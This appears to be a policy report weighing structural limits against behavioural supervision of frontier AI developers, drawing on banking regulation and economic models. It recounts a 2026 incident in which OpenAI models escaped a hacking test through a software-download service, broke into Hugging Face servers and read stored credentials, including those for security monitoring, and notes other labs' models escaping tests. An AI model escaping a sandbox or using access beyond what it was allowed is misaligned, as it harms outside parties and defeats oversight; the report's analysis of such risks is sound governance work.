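# Structural Limits and Behavioural Supervision as Ways to Manage Risk-Taking at AI Developers

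## Risk-taking at AI companies and two ways to restrain it

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The handful of companies that do this can gain speed, revenue or capability by accepting a chance of serious harm, much of which would fall on people outside the company. Policymakers have two broad ways to restrain them. Structural limits fix what a company may do or how it is organised, while behavioural supervision lets outsiders watch how it makes decisions and correct it. Governments have used both on banks for decades.

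In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring. Hugging Face found that the models had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently linked to the test or a similar one, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. By 26 September OpenAI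 had warned more than 100 organisations about unintended activity by its models, as TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported.

People at OpenAI made several decisions that allowed the breach to happen or continue. The company deliberately tested the models with weaker safeguards than its public products carry, to learn what they were capable of. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains this choice and describes a failure to pass on information. In late May an internal team saw a model using internet access that it should not have had, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not grasp what the earlier sightings meant. Axios reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. After the early-July incident,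 OpenAI rebuilt the software service that the models had been misusing and restarted the tests. The models were inside Hugging Face within days. OpenAI began to stop the test runs on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly announced the intrusion.

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees warned top executives, months before the breach, that the newest models were not adequately monitored during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them.

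People disagree about whether OpenAI was badly run or whether other companies in its place would have done much the same. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November and blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has tested the allegations. David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI before leaving, also faults the culture. Robinson argues in an essay that the company fixes safety problems only once they have appeared, according to a summary in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. However, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their own models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*,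 Dario Amodei (2026) calls it a mistake to treat the breach as the failure of one company. Amodei runs Anthropic, a direct competitor, so the remark is at least not self-serving. Both views can be partly right, because OpenAI may have been worse than its rivals while all of them faced the same pressures.

### Why a developer may take more risk than society would accept

Risk-taking is a company's choice to accept a chance of serious harm, to itself or to others, in return for speed, revenue or capability. Some of it is worthwhile, since a developer that accepted no risk would never release anything. It becomes excessive when the company considers only part of the possible harm.

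Suppose that skipping a month of security work brings a developer $100 million in earlier sales but carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $50 billion. The developer's expected loss is $10 million, so it profits from skipping the work. But the expected loss to everyone, including the developer, is $510 million, far more than the $100 million gained. Economists call the part of the loss that falls on others an externality. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* likewise argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

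Courts can make the company bear some of that cost, though perhaps not much. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its models more than 80 times during testing, though this does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation by both entities, the penalty would be roughly $400,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger total. California also wants an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, which might cost the company far more. Still, a penalty of around $400,000 would not change the sum in the example above.

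Outsiders also gain from AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, every delay also harms people. OpenAI's leaders have argued that spreading the technology widely makes society safer, because people then build up defences against its dangers. A company that collects only a fraction of these benefits might even move too slowly. This is a serious objection to the claim that developers generally move too fast, but it does much less to excuse particular shortcuts. Taking a month to improve monitoring would delay the cures by about a month. The model mainly responsible for the July breach was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

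Even if the law made a developer pay for every dollar of harm, the developer could not pay more than it owns, and its shareholders would lose at most what they had invested. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, one ten times larger costs its owners nothing extra, so they have no financial reason to prevent the additional harm. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of misbehaving models could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage across the internet. This is a forecast, and according to the same essay the July breach did minimal economic damage. The argument that limited losses encourage risk-taking therefore rests more on reasoning about incentives than on any loss that has happened. Insurance would help if it existed on the right scale, because insurers charge careless customers more.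 But Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that insurers have no trusted independent basis for judging catastrophic risks from AI.

Rivalry adds to the pressure, because a developer that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, removing any single company would slow progress by less than 10%, and only if its staff and computing power were kept from its rivals. The likelier result, on this view, is that both would go to the rivals and speed up progress, while the most cautious company lost its influence for nothing. The figure is a personal estimate, but the argument does not require it to be exact. Each company can have good reason to hurry even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Amodei has long answered that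 companies could instead compete to be the safest, which the essay calls a "race to the top". That would work only if customers and investors could tell which company is safer.

At present, customers mostly cannot tell how much risk a developer is taking. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield stress that nobody had noticed at the time. Anthropic's customers therefore could not have known either. Executives have a similar difficulty inside the company, because a late release is obvious but an accident that never happened is not. Developers also have no common way to measure risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how many of them look at "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to some baseline. The baseline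 may be the company's own previous model or a competitor's current one. Each new model can then seem to add little risk while the total keeps rising.

### Structural measures and behavioural supervision

A structural measure is a rule or arrangement that sets what a company may do or how it is organised, whatever its intentions. Behavioural supervision is ongoing outside oversight of how a company makes decisions, including its risk controls, culture and incentives.

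The two approaches lead to different remedies for the July breach. A structural rule might forbid any test of hacking ability on machines with a route to the internet, however good the company's reasons. A behavioural supervisor would start with the decision of 27 June and ask who let the test continue, what they knew about the sightings in May, whether release dates influenced them, and what would have happened to an employee who stopped the run. Either remedy could have failed. OpenAI had already cut off internet access for many of these tests, and the models got out through a service with a limited connection for downloading software, so a rule would have had to close a gap that the company had overlooked. Two employees did raise the alarm, but executives overruled them, so an outside supervisor would have needed enough power to make executives listen.

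Of five measures that come up often in AI policy, a compute cap is the most plainly structural. It limits the computing power a company may use, for example in one training run. The limit is the same for careful and careless companies, and an inspector can check it by measuring computing power, without judging the management. A ring-fence is also structural, although it changes the company's organisation and leaves the activity lawful. It keeps one activity in a legally separate unit with its own board and resources inside the same corporate group. An embedded evaluator, which belongs to behavioural supervision, is an outside assessor with continuing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI promised this kind of access to four organisations in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

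A rule that makes executives wait several years for their bonuses, and forfeit them if serious harm comes to light, fits better with behavioural supervision than with structural limits. It leaves the company free to run a test or release a model, but changes what the people in charge stand to gain. Somebody also has to judge whether an executive's conduct justifies taking the bonus away. The rule does resemble a structural limit in that its wording is fixed and applies to every company alike.

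A release licence would combine a structural limit with behavioural supervision. The law would bar a developer from releasing a model without a licence, however good its intentions. But officials would decide whether each model qualified, largely on evidence from the developer's own tests, so they would also have to decide how far to trust the developer. Something close to this happened in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6, with the government approving access customer by customer. Under that arrangement, officials would have to make a separate judgement for each customer.

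How much judgement a regulator must use in licensing depends on how specific the licence conditions are. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places regulation on a spectrum from principles, such as a requirement that frontier AI systems be safe and secure, to specific rules, such as a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities according to a set protocol. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The chapter recommends starting mainly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. It assumes, among other things, that developers know best how to improve safety practices, that their incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed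 rules. The last assumption matters most for the choice between principles and rules, because a regulator with too little expertise to write a good rule may also lack the expertise to recognise a bad safety case. For this reason, Schuett and colleagues want governments to build up their capacity urgently.

The word "behavioural" has two other uses that cause confusion. AI researchers usually mean the behaviour of models, such as cheating on a test or hiding a mistake, whereas behavioural supervision concerns the behaviour of the company that built the model. In competition law, a structural remedy typically makes a company sell off part of its business, and a behavioural remedy makes it promise to act in a certain way, such as supplying rivals on fair terms. A competition lawyer would probably call a compute cap a behavioural remedy, since it restricts conduct without breaking up the company.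 Here it counts as structural, because it sets a fixed limit and requires no continuing judgement about how the company makes decisions.

Most of the evidence on both approaches comes from banking. Banks too can keep the gains from a risk while depositors or taxpayers absorb the worst losses, and governments have split them up, ring-fenced them, limited their bonuses and stationed supervisors in their offices, often for long enough that researchers could study the results. The comparison is weakest on measurement. A bank's capital ratio divides its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first, by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Banks have failed while reporting healthy ratios, but supervisors can compare ratios between banks, track them over time and act when one falls too low. AI has no agreed equivalent. Ziosi and colleagues contrast AI with American aviation, where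 the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and with British nuclear power, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra precautions. These indicate what a model could do, but much less about how likely or severe harm would be. Banking losses are also mainly financial, and a government can replace money, while a loss of control over an AI system might be irreversible. Banking is therefore a better guide to how companies respond to limits and supervisors than to where limits on AI should be set.

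## Limits or incentives: what economic theory says

A government that wants a frontier AI developer to take fewer risks can forbid some of those risks, or it can change what the developer stands to gain or lose and leave the decisions to the company. Two economic models show which facts this choice depends on. They were developed with schoolteachers and air pollution in mind, so they fit AI loosely in places.

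### Paying for work that an employer can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and good writing. AI developers have a similar problem because they can score a model's capability on benchmarks, but a year without a serious accident may mean either that staff were careful or that they were lucky.

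In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, here capability and safety. The employer can measure capability work, with some random error, but cannot measure safety work at all. The worker therefore receives a fixed wage plus a reward of a1 for each unit of measured capability. The best value of a1 depends on these quantities:

- B1 and B2 are the values to the employer of one more unit of capability work and one more unit of safety work.
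- C11 and C22 are the rates at which capability work and safety work become more burdensome as the worker does more of them.
- C12 is the amount by which extra work on one task makes the other more burdensome. It is positive when the tasks compete for the worker's time and attention.
- r is the worker's dislike of risk, and s1² is the variance of the error in measuring capability. Multiplied together, they show how costly it is to make pay depend partly on luck.

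The worker adds capability work until one more unit is as burdensome as the reward is attractive. Safety work earns no reward, so the worker does only as much as they are willing to do anyway. If the employer raises a1 slightly, capability work rises by 1/(C11 − C12²/C22) times the increase, and safety work falls by C12/C22 for every unit of capability work added. The employer's net gain from each added unit is B1 − B2·C12/C22 − a1, which is the value of the capability work, minus the value of the safety work it displaces, minus the burden on the worker. But a higher a1 also makes the worker's income less certain, and compensating for that costs an extra r·s1²·a1. At the best rate the gain and the cost are equal:

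(B1 − B2·C12/C22 − a1) / (C11 − C12²/C22) = r·s1²·a1

Solving for a1 gives

a1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·s1²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

Suppose C11 = C22 = 1, C12 = 0.5, r·s1² = 1 and B1 = 1. If safety work is worth as much as capability work (B2 = 1), the best rate is 0.5/1.75, or about 0.29. If safety work is worth twice as much (B2 = 2), the best rate is zero, because each unit of capability work displaces half a unit of safety work, and the two amounts are worth the same. The best rate would still be zero in this case even if better benchmarks let the employer measure capability perfectly (s1² = 0). With B2 = 3, the best rate would be negative, meaning the employer should pay people to do less capability work.

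An employer that cared only about its own profit would choose a higher rate. If it bore a tenth of the harm from neglected safety work, it would act as though B2 were 0.2 instead of 2 and set the rate at about 0.51.

The argument for low rewards assumes that staff will do some safety work without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume the same about teachers and the skills that tests miss. This assumption is plausible for at least some people at AI companies, such as the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring. But if a worker would do no safety work anyway, cutting their reward would only reduce capability work. The argument also assumes that safety and capability work compete for workers' effort. If safety work made capability work easier, C12 would be negative, and with C12 = −0.5 and B2 = 1 the best rate would rise to 0.86.

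### Dividing jobs and banning distractions

An employer can avoid much of this problem by giving the two tasks to different people. A capability specialist has no safety work to neglect, so the terms containing C12 disappear and the best rate is B1/(1 + r·s1²·C11), which is 0.5 with the same numbers. The safety specialist gets a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar result for two equally able workers who divide many small tasks between them. They find that each task should belong to only one worker, and that one worker should get all the easily measured tasks, have stronger rewards and work harder.

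They warn, however, that employers can divide work less freely than their model assumes. A factory cannot always separate producing quickly from producing well, and AI developers may have the same difficulty. OpenAI's on-call staff made a safety decision in the middle of capability work when they received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. A separate safety team would have helped only if it had seen the alert and had the authority to stop the run.

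The employer can also ban activities that compete with the work it wants done. Many offices forbid personal phone calls, because a ban is easier to enforce than a rule that calls may take up 2% of the day. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure the main job, the more of these competing activities an employer should ban. They see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to poor measurement. This is probably the best theoretical argument for structural measures at AI developers. If nobody can measure safety well enough to reward it, a regulator can instead remove some of the opportunities that draw effort away from it. The drawback is that the best policy in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model sometimes bans a more valuable activity and allows a less valuable one, because the more valuable one would take up too much of the worker's time.

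Researchers cited in the paper studied electronics firms that could either employ their own salespeople or use independent agents, who were free to sell other companies' products too. Difficulty in measuring each person's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own salespeople. This gives some support to the theory's link between poor measurement and tighter control, although selling electronic parts carries none of the catastrophic risks that matter in AI.

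### Fixing a price or fixing a quantity

A further difficulty for a regulator outside the company is that it does not know what precautions cost. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman considers a regulator that wants a firm to supply a good, such as clean air. The regulator can order a fixed quantity, or set a price per unit and let the firm decide how much to supply. The two methods would give the same result if the regulator knew the firm's costs exactly.

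Now suppose that precautions turn out to be more expensive than the regulator expected. A firm under orders supplies the full amount anyway and spends too much on it. A firm facing a price cuts back, so the public gets less protection. Weitzman measures the expected advantage of the price over the quantity as

D = s²(B'' + C'') / (2C''²)

s² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more unit. C'' is the rate at which marginal cost rises as the firm supplies more. B'' is the rate at which the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is usually negative because each further unit helps less. A price works better than a quantity when D is positive, and worse when D is negative.

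With B'' = −4, C'' = 1 and s² = 1, D is −1.5. Suppose marginal cost is 1 higher than expected. Under a price, the firm supplies one unit less than planned. On that unit, the firm saves 0.5 more than the price and the public loses 2 more than the price, for a net loss of 1.5. If marginal cost is 1 lower than expected, the firm supplies one unit more than planned and the net loss is again 1.5. A compute cap is a quantity control, where the good supplied is the computing power that a developer agrees not to use. In this example, a cap is therefore better than a price. With B'' = −0.5 instead, D would be +0.25 and a price would be better.

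The result depends on whether harm rises gradually or suddenly. Weitzman gives the example of a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution. Near that level, slightly more pollution does a lot of damage, so it is risky to set a price and hope that firms respond as expected. AI may have similar thresholds, for instance if a model just capable enough to evade its developer's monitoring were far more dangerous than a slightly weaker one. If risk grows smoothly with capability, the case for a cap is weaker.

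The basic formula also assumes that errors about costs and errors about benefits are unrelated, but in AI they may well be correlated. If a model turns out to be unusually powerful, the developer loses more revenue by holding back, and everyone else benefits more from its restraint. Under a price, the developer would then cut its precautions just when they mattered most. In Weitzman's extended formula, a covariance of 0.5 between the two errors lowers D from −1.5 to −2.

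The case for a price is stronger with several firms, because those with low costs take more precautions, those with high costs take fewer, and their deviations partly cancel out. With five developers whose costs were unrelated, the same starting numbers would give D = +0.1, a slight advantage for a price. If their costs moved together perfectly, D would stay at −1.5. The leading developers use similar chips and methods, so their costs are probably related. Cancelling out also works only if one company's extra care makes up for another's carelessness, which it would not do if a single escaped model could cause the disaster.

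*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) finds that when several governments regulate at once, each should still follow the original rule, using its own costs and benefits, provided that the uncertainties in different places are unrelated. A country that counted only the harm within its borders would probably have a flatter benefit curve than the world as a whole, so it might choose a price when a cap would be better for everyone.

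### Liability and insurance as prices

Liability works roughly like a price, because a developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take precautions but can choose which ones. It has one advantage over the price in Weitzman's model, which is the same for every unit. A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would face the whole damage curve, including any steep part, and could use its own knowledge of costs to avoid that part. If liability worked perfectly, there would be little need for a cap.

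Some technology executives think existing pressures are enough. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a conference in September 2026, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He called safety an engineering problem and argued that market forces already discourage companies from releasing products they do not trust (Infobae, 2026, *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones*). Nvidia profits from the rapid growth of AI, which is a reason for caution about his claim but does not make it wrong.

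Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in a post that developers would face "significant" liability if their models caused harm, and that Meta had delayed its AI agent Muse to make it more secure (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). He also sees an incentive in customer demand, because customers will not want agents that fail to do what they ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). In terms of the two-task model, Zuckerberg is claiming that the market already rewards safety work.

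That is probably true of some safety work. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt other people. Competition does push developers to prevent the first kind. A company that stopped its models from inventing facts, for example, would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Customers have much less reason to punish harm to outsiders, particularly if it is rare. Trout's example of such harm, given seven months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, was a model that gets out during testing and commits major cybercrimes. Zuckerberg's example of Muse concerns a product that Meta wanted people to use, whereas the July breach mainly involved a model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

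Liability would have to cover the harm to outsiders, and the usual objection is that developers may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay. Trout asked which companies could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one firm. Trout thinks Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, but many start-ups could plausibly go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge because the answer depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. The figures date from mid-2025, which is old for companies growing this quickly. Meta's agreement in 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over claims that it designed its social networks to addict children is consistent with Trout's view of the largest firms. Meta did not admit wrongdoing, but if the claims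 were right, the prospect of a very large bill had not deterred it.

The result surprised Trout, whose earlier work had treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem, and it deserves some weight for that reason. But it applies to a loss of $20 billion, a figure Trout chose because of the limits of insurance, not as an estimate of how bad an accident could be. Damage of several hundred billion dollars, which Amodei fears, could exhaust the funds of even some of the largest companies.

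Trout argues that other causes of excessive risk-taking, including the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders, matter more than developers' inability to pay for accidents. Rivals can also copy safety research, so each company has less reason to pay for it. Trout thinks that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This is an intuition rather than evidence, but if it is right, making developers able to pay would not be enough to make them careful.

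Insurance could turn a remote threat of liability into a regular premium. In the earlier example, where the developer skips a month of security work, suppose the law made the developer pay for the harm to outsiders and an insurer covered $20 billion of it. The 1% chance of disaster would add $200 million to the insurer's expected costs. An insurer that knew about the skipped work would raise the premium by at least that much, which is twice what the developer gained by skipping it.

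There is currently little such pressure. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim, so most catastrophic AI risk is uninsured. Trout proposes requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. Under this proposal, no developer could meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research.

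An insured company may take less care because it no longer bears its losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer therefore reduces risk only if it watches its customers closely. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts its premiums to the findings. But insurers have done badly with dangers they had not imagined, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some AI risks may be of that kind.

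### Supervision and the missing numbers

An insurer that inspects nuclear plants is doing something close to behavioural supervision, which has no obvious place in either economic model because a supervisor neither sets a price nor fixes a quantity. It is most useful to treat supervision as a source of information in these models. Suppose, in the two-task model with B2 = 2, that supervisors could measure safety work as accurately as the employer measures capability work. The general version of the formula then gives a reward of about 0.27 for capability, instead of zero, and 0.93 for safety, so good supervision would allow a company to reward both kinds of work. In Weitzman's model, supervisors who learned enough about a developer's costs to halve s² would also halve D, so the choice between a price and a cap would matter less.

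The lack of any agreed measure of AI risk suggests that supervisors are a long way from measuring safety that well. Developers would also learn what supervisors look for and concentrate on that, much as teachers teach to the test.

No one knows the values that decide between a price and a cap either. With C'' = 1, the answer changes when B'' passes −1, and no accident record is long enough to show which side of −1 AI is on. Weitzman suspects that this kind of ignorance favours quantities, because prices can go disastrously wrong in more situations than quantities can. This is a reasonable argument for limits where the possible harm is irreversible. However, the formula assumes that the regulator has set both the price and the quantity as well as it can. A cap that lobbying had pushed far too high would give little protection, even if the damage curve were steep.

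A cap also has to apply to something regulators can measure. Weitzman points out that pollution seeping from an open-pit mine may be impossible to measure, while an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Computing power is also easier to check than danger, but limiting it may not limit danger. A developer that reached its cap could still make its models more capable through better training methods, and a tighter cap would give it more reason to try.

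## Splitting a developer into separate companies or functions

Splitting up a company can stop the people who profit from a risk from also deciding whether to take it, and it can keep a disaster in one business from causing another to fail. Lawmakers or owners can split a developer to different degrees. The most complete split puts two activities into separate companies. A more limited one keeps the company whole but lets an outside body choose its directors, and the most limited gives some staff enough independence to overrule their colleagues.

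### Separate companies and ring-fenced units

Congress imposed the most drastic split in American banking with the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, after thousands of banks had failed. The Act separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which help companies and governments issue shares and bonds and sell them to the public. According to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, it permitted no connection between the two. J.P. Morgan kept its deposit business, and several of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley.

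The Act still let commercial banks deal in government bonds and lend to investment banks. The boundary also moved over time, because the Act only stopped a bank from affiliating with a firm "engaged principally" in underwriting. In 1987 the Federal Reserve decided that an affiliate could earn up to 5% of its revenue from otherwise forbidden underwriting without counting as "engaged principally" in it. It raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% in 1996. Congress repealed the ban on affiliation in 1999, when several large banks already owned substantial securities businesses.

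One argument for the Act was that a bank that both made loans and underwrote securities would cheat investors. If a borrower was in trouble, the bank could help it sell bonds to the public and use the proceeds to repay the bank's own loan. Kroszner and Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, compared the performance of bonds that commercial banks underwrote in the 1920s with that of similar bonds underwritten by investment banks. They found no sign that the commercial banks' bonds were worse, and those bonds defaulted less often. They argue that investors knew about the conflict of interest and would have paid less for bonds they distrusted, so the banks had to underwrite good ones.

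Underwriting does not seem to have caused many bank failures either. White (1986) found in *Before the Glass-Steagall Act* that about 26% of all national banks failed between 1930 and 1933, compared with about 7% of those with securities affiliates or large bond departments. Those banks were larger than average, which probably explains part of the gap.

These findings count against two of the reasons for the Act, but only partly against separation in general. In the 1920s the people at risk were the customers who bought the bonds, and they could protect themselves by offering a lower price. Hugging Face was an outsider to OpenAI's test, so it could not protect itself in this way.

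Banks that underwrote securities could do so in an internal department or keep the business further from their lending. In *Organization Structure and Credibility* (1995), Kroszner and Rajan found evidence that banks which kept underwriting and lending further apart got higher prices for the bonds they underwrote, because investors trusted their judgement more. They concluded that regulators' interest in "firewalls" may be reasonable, but that the market might push banks to build them anyway. A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, *Securities Activities in Banking Conglomerates* (1997), recommended correcting the distortions caused by the government's safety net for banks, then letting each bank decide where to put its securities business. The equivalent for AI would be to leave a developer's organisation alone and rely on liability, which works only up to the amount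 the developer can pay.

Britain chose a weaker separation after the 2008 financial crisis. Its ring-fencing rules came into force in 2019 and, according to Retail Banker International's *UK ring fencing rule review*, cover groups with more than £35 billion in core deposits that also do investment banking. Such a group may keep both businesses, but it must put retail banking into a separate legal entity, so that households can still reach their deposits and make payments if the investment bank collapses. The ring-fenced bank has its own capital and its own board, and at least half of the board must be independent non-executive directors. It can still pay dividends to its parent and trade with its sister companies, but it must trade with them on the terms it would offer an unrelated company.

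The obvious weakness is that the parent is still the ring-fenced bank's only shareholder, and can eventually replace directors who refuse to pay a dividend the group badly needs. In 2012 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards warned that banks would test the fence and asked for it to be "electrified", and Parliament gave the authorities a reserve power to break up a group that undermined it. No large British banking group has collapsed since 2019, so nobody knows whether ring-fenced boards would stand up to a desperate parent. The government's own resolve has had one smaller test, in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank's British arm failed. HSBC's ring-fenced bank bought it over a weekend, and ministers exempted the new subsidiary from parts of the regime to make the rescue possible. The exemption was probably the right decision, but ministers made it under pressure.

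The British government now wants to loosen its ring-fencing rules while keeping the ring fence. HM Treasury's *Ring Fencing Consultation* (2026), which closed on 8 September, followed a review published in May. ShareCompare (2026) reported that ring-fenced banks would be allowed to use up to 10% of their ring-fenced assets for currently prohibited activities. This resembles the Federal Reserve's 5% limit of 1987, although the British plan would write the exception explicitly into law. According to A&O Shearman's *HMT consults on ring-fencing reform* (2026), the reforms need both new legislation and changes to the regulator's rulebook. The government will also review the £35 billion threshold every three years, with a view to raising it as deposits grow, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

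The change most relevant to AI concerns operational services, such as computing. The existing rules broadly stop a ring-fenced bank from taking these services from the rest of its group, unless a dedicated service company provides them. Linklaters' *PRA Proposes Deletion of Shared Services Rules* (2026) calls the proposal to drop this restriction the most operationally significant reform since ring-fencing began. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, argues in *CP10/26* (2026) that dropping it would not weaken the protection of the core bank. Ring-fenced banks would follow the same rules on keeping services running as other banks, and their customers might benefit from the savings.

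Sharing systems may be a sensible trade-off for banks, because a shared payroll system does not carry trading losses from one company to another. For an AI developer, shared systems are the most likely route for trouble to spread. During the July breach, OpenAI's models read hundreds of the company's stored secrets. A testing subsidiary with its own board would not have prevented this if it had used its parent's passwords and software services. To be useful, an AI ring-fence would need rules on sharing network connections, credentials, computing power, staff and models between units. Even then, it would mainly protect the developer's other businesses. A ring-fence around OpenAI's testing unit would have protected Hugging Face only if it had also blocked the unit's route to the internet.

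Creating a separate company can also worsen the problem of limited liability. In the earlier example, a developer gained $100 million by skipping security work at a 1% risk of disaster, but would do the work if it had to pay for all the harm and could afford to. Suppose it moves its testing into a subsidiary with $5 billion in assets. Courts do not usually make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts, so the group can lose at most $5 billion. Its expected loss falls to $50 million, and skipping the work becomes profitable again.

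Companies in other dangerous industries appear to have used separate corporations to limit their liability. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. A law that requires AI developers to put their riskiest work in a separate subsidiary should therefore make the parent company guarantee the subsidiary's debts. Otherwise, the law might give the owners protection from liability that they already wanted.

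### Separating the layers of the AI industry

Several proposals would split up AI companies for a different reason, to curb the market power of a few firms. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes the industry as a stack of layers, from chips and cloud computing up through models to applications. Parts of the stack are highly concentrated, and some companies operate in several layers at once. A company that both rents out computing power and trains models could favour its own models over those of its customers. Separating the two businesses would remove that incentive. An earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023), lists the harms of concentration as distorted markets, less investment, weaker innovation, harm to users, and threats to national security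 and resilience. The harms to users, security and resilience overlap with safety, but most of the list is about getting more and better AI.

*Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, suggests that a government could keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, or stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, seven companies bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one, and that five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. The buyers included Nvidia and AMD, which the second rule would have barred because they design chips.

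A competition authority could reasonably worry about a supplier that owns part of its customer, but the ban's effect on safety is less clear. The suppliers' new shares carry no vote on general matters, and Zinner points out that their contractual rights over Anthropic's financing don't show that any of them has used those rights to pressure the company. Cutting off their money might slow Anthropic down, which some people worried about AI risk would welcome. Antimonopoly advocates might back the same law, but they would see a slower industry as a drawback, because they argue partly that concentration discourages investment.

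Another of the AI Now Institute's suggestions, barring foundation model companies from other AI markets, comes closest to separating frontier research from products. The developer would sell access to its models, and other companies would build the chat assistants and coding tools. A stricter version would put frontier research into a company that sells nothing. This might have helped with one of the causes of the July breach, since OpenAI's executives had defended the pace of testing by pointing to release dates. However, the research company would need money, and if it came from a product company waiting for the next model, their contract would bring back the deadlines. The breach also came mainly from a research model, so in that case the danger lay in the research.

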